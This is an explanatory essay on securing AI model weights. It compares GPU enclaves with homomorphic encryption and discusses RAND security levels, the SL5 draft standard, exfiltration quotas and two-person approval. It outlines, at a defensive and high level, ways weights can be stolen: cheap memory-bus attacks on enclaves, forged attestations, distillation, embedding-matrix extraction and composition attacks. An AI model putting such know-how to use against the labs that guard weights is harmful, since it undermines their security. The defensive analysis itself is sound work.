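OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for six new security measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, one of these, trusted computing for AI accelerators, would let an owner verify a GPU cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they are loaded. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has also asked for secure execution paths in processors and accelerators.

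OpenAI describes access controls, monitoring, audits and a review before each deployment for models in other countries' data centres, and says some models may be too risky for certain environments. Anthropic's main public statement on the subject is its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, which sets out design principles. Neither company's statements show that it runs its main services in enclaves. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says only that both are probably building such systems.

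The most detailed work on level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to counter attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are sections of a network with no outside connections, not protected areas on a chip. But it also requires chip-level protection inside them, in case an attacker takes over the host or physically attacks the hardware.

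Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators don't yet meet this standard. Blackwell, for instance, relies on the processor's enclave to isolate its memory and check its code. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft advises AI companies to approach chip makers early.

Other experts also give enclaves high priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible improvements by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. The group judged simpler projects, such as a shared library of security tools, to be the most cost-effective.

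These recommendations are less independent than they look, so the technical arguments for them need to be judged on their merits. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs (now Irregular) worked on both the 2024 RAND report and *AI Security Priorities*, and the SL5 draft thanks two other Irregular staff. Irregular sells security assessments to AI companies, a conflict of interest that Gekker and colleagues disclose.

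### Where companies use enclaves

The largest deployments protect users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute handle requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta has a similar system for WhatsApp. Each company supplies the model and runs the service, and the enclave's main purpose is to stop the company from reading what users send. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the systems that watch for abuse.

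These services show that enclaves can work at scale, but they provide little evidence of whether enclaves can hide weights from a hostile host. When Apple runs its own servers, for example, it doesn't need to protect its model from an outside host.

Other products protect weights on someone else's machines. In 2025, Google announced that customers could run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres on NVIDIA Blackwell servers with confidential computing. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a general method in which the owner encrypts a model inside a container image, the standard package for cloud software. Only an enclave that has passed attestation can decrypt the model.

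In March 2026, the cloud company Corvex launched a product for third-party clouds that combines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs with Intel TDX. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026) states that the product keeps the weights encrypted within GPU memory. That is misleading for the H100, which holds the weights unencrypted in its memory, and probably for the B200 too.

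Vendors sell these products because some customers won't send their data to an outside service and some owners won't hand over their weights. Fortanix's *How model owners can deploy closed weight models without fearing IP theft* argues that this standoff delays access to advanced models. Fortanix sells a solution, so its claim that model owners need not fear theft deserves caution. Enclaves are weakest on a customer's premises, where using one is still clearly safer than delivering readable weights but riskier than keeping the model in-house.

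### Where companies use homomorphic encryption

FHE is also in everyday use, but for much smaller tasks. Apple uses it to look up information about an unknown caller without learning the number, and to recognise landmarks in photographs. Microsoft's Edge browser uses homomorphic encryption to check whether saved passwords appear in lists of leaked ones.

A simplified lookup shows why these tasks suit homomorphic encryption. Suppose a server has four records, 20, 50, 10 and 70, and a phone needs to retrieve the third. The phone encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends the four ciphertexts, which all look random. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the matching record and adds the results. The sum is an encryption of 10, which only the phone can decrypt, so the phone gets the record without revealing to the server which one it requested.

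This takes one round of multiplication by known numbers, so the server doesn't have to bootstrap. The query and the answer are small, and the user holds the only key. Apple's landmark search works on the same principle. The phone runs the neural network without encryption to turn part of the photograph into a short list of numbers. The server only compares the encrypted list with the lists for known landmarks, which takes multiplications and additions.

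A language model has only one of these advantages, which is that the user can hold the key, and it loses that one when the owner encrypts the weights. These lookups show that homomorphic encryption is dependable enough for ordinary products, but all of them hide only the user's query from the server, which can still read its own data.

At least one company, DataKrypto, sells homomorphic encryption for protecting AI models as well as data. Its product, FHEnom for AI, also uses enclaves, according to SecurityWeek's *DataKrypto Launches Homomorphic Encryption Framework to Secure Enterprise AI Models*, so its customers still depend on trusted hardware.

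### Testing the engineers' argument

The argument for enclaves has five parts, and they aren't equally strong.

The clearest reason to choose enclaves over FHE is speed. A well-configured enclave typically slows a GPU by a few per cent, while FHE makes an 8-billion-weight model thousands of times slower, even in setups that let the host read the weights. Owners of very dangerous models might accept a larger slowdown than an enclave causes, but even an owner willing to run a model at a tenth of its normal speed couldn't use FHE.

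Enclaves also run models without modification. Egan, in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, calls performance and compatibility with existing code crucial for commercial adoption. An enclave does the same arithmetic as an ordinary server, so the owner doesn't have to approximate softmax or retrain the model. But RAND expects that the popular machine-learning platforms used to run models would fail a strict level 4 review because they depend on so much outside code. Securing those platforms or writing a replacement to reach that level would take a great deal of work.

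Enclaves run at a useful speed on some existing GPUs, and they protect the weights from the host's software if the firmware is up to date. They need particular GPUs with a confidential mode, paired with particular processors, and the chips on sale don't resist physical attacks. FHE also runs on existing GPUs, and it doesn't need a confidential mode.

Returning answers is simpler with an enclave. The program inside encrypts each answer with the user's key and sends it, even if the weights' owner is offline. When the weights are encrypted under FHE, someone who holds a key has to either help decrypt every answer or trust the host and the user not to work together. This advantage of enclaves may last longest, because faster FHE hardware wouldn't change it.

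Finally, attestation lets the owner check which program will handle the weights. FHE has no equivalent, so the host could cheat as described earlier. But FHE also has less need for such checks, because the host's program never has readable weights to leak. The owner only has to trust the much smaller system that decrypts answers. Several recent attacks have also forged attestations. Attestation gives enclaves a real advantage against an intruder who controls only software, but a much smaller one against someone who can attach a device to the memory.

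### The case against enclaves

An owner who uses an enclave has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to design the chip correctly, keep the signing keys secret and disclose flaws promptly, and can't check the manufacturer's work. Egan notes that hardware vendors and cloud companies are developing the protocols for AI with limited input from other security researchers, which makes undiscovered mistakes more likely.

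Enclaves also fail without warning. An owner may follow every recommendation and then learn that a device costing less than $200 defeats the protection. A patch can prevent further theft but can't recover weights that someone has already copied. Even RAND, on the enclave page of its security guide, repeats a company's description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which the memory-bus attacks contradict.

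FHE's secrecy doesn't depend on the host's hardware. According to IBM Research's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, the data stays encrypted at rest, in transit and during processing. An attacker who controlled the operating system, replaced the memory and opened the chip would still find only ciphertexts. Enclaves don't give a model on a customer's premises this protection.

FHE can also fail unexpectedly. Its security rests on ring-LWE, a lattice problem, and confidence in such problems can weaken suddenly. Yilei Chen's claimed quantum attack of April 2024 shook that confidence for only a few days, until other researchers found a flaw, but Anthropic's separate algorithm of November 2026 does apply to some versions of ring-LWE. A mathematical break would also let hosts and thieves decrypt every copy of the weights they had kept, without access to the owner's machines. Enclave systems usually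 encrypt stored weights with AES, which doesn't depend on lattices, though the key exchange that delivers the AES key may rely on lattices or other mathematical problems.

FHE still needs trusted hardware, because some machine has to hold the secret key, ideally in an enclave or a hardware security module. Trusting one small machine in the owner's building instead of many elsewhere would be a large improvement. That is the best reason to keep working on encrypted-weight FHE, but it doesn't help an owner who has to deploy a model now. If a host is too dangerous for an enclave, the practical alternative is to keep the weights off that host.

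### What neither method prevents

A useful model has to give users readable answers, and those answers contain information about the model. In distillation, an attacker sends a model many questions and trains a new model to imitate the replies. The new model has different weights but may behave similarly on the topics the attacker asked about. Neither enclaves nor FHE can stop this, because the attacker only needs an ordinary account.

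In model extraction, an attacker tries to recover the weights themselves. RAND cites researchers who recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary access. The method works because a model computes its scores for every token from a much shorter list of numbers. If that list had only two entries, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns, and an attacker with enough sets could work out the patterns. The method reveals one matrix, up to a recombination of its columns, but not the layers before it. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about extracting a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

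Providers can limit each account's queries and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Encrypting the prompts makes this harder because the provider can no longer read them. The provider can run the monitoring program inside an enclave. With FHE, the monitoring would have to run on encrypted data, and somebody would have to decrypt the result.

Protecting weights during inference also doesn't help if a thief has already stolen them during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside an enclave or destroying all unencrypted copies afterwards. IBM Research describes training on encrypted data, which produces a model that only the key holder can decrypt. This is possible in principle, but a 1,000-fold slowdown would turn a three-month training run into one of 250 years. Researchers also need to study models after training, and RAND notes that many debugging and interpretability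 tools give users full access to the weights.

Approved code can leak weights too. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. One call is harmless, but calling it for every position copies the whole model. Code that lets an engineer choose how to measure the model's error can leak weights less obviously, because a suitable choice makes each result depend on a particular weight. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related "composition attack", in which an intruder combines several permitted operations into one that sends out data. They suggest merging each task into a single larger program that reviewers can check as a whole. Under FHE, the same danger applies to the rules for decrypting answers.

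A rival with enough computers may not need the weights, because it can use a developer's methods to train an equivalent model. An employee can carry those methods in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

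### Safeguards alongside enclaves

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because such large files take a long time to copy out. At level 3, RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code on the weights but giving each a quota of, for example, 1 gigabyte of output a month. A thief might need only four bits per weight for a usable copy, so a trillion weights come to 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to take it all, but 50 together would need ten months. RAND advises owners to assume that even a tenth of the data might be enough, which would cut the time to about four years for one researcher and one month for 50. The quota is therefore strong against one insider but weak against an intruder who controls many accounts.

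Level 4 limits the total rate at which data can leave the protected system and enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with a cable that can't carry data any faster. RAND suggests a limit of around 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. In the Blackwell tests described earlier, four GPUs produced about 2,400 tokens per second from a smaller model. At 17 bits per token, a server running at that speed all year would send out about 160 gigabytes, about three times the limit. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued over such limits. They suit a model that a company uses internally, but a busy public service would need a looser limit. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing traffic in 2025, as part of stronger protections for its more capable models.

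Such limits do little to protect a decryption key, which is small enough to slip through, so owners also need separate controls on the keys and the encrypted files.

Two-person approval guards against insiders and stolen accounts. RAND wants at least two people to approve every change to code that handles weights, even in an emergency. At level 4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND would let only 20 people make such copies, though its experts disagreed about how small these groups need to be.

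These safeguards matter because any one of them may fail. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, and each layer should work even if all the others fail. An enclave counts as at most one layer. By this standard, engineers should have to repair an enclave after a new attack on it is published, but the attack alone should not be enough to steal the weights.

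RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility that combines several such layers. The system is divided into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical proofs are used to check the most important components. RAND now says that owners could build such a level 5 facility with proven technology. These centres have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.
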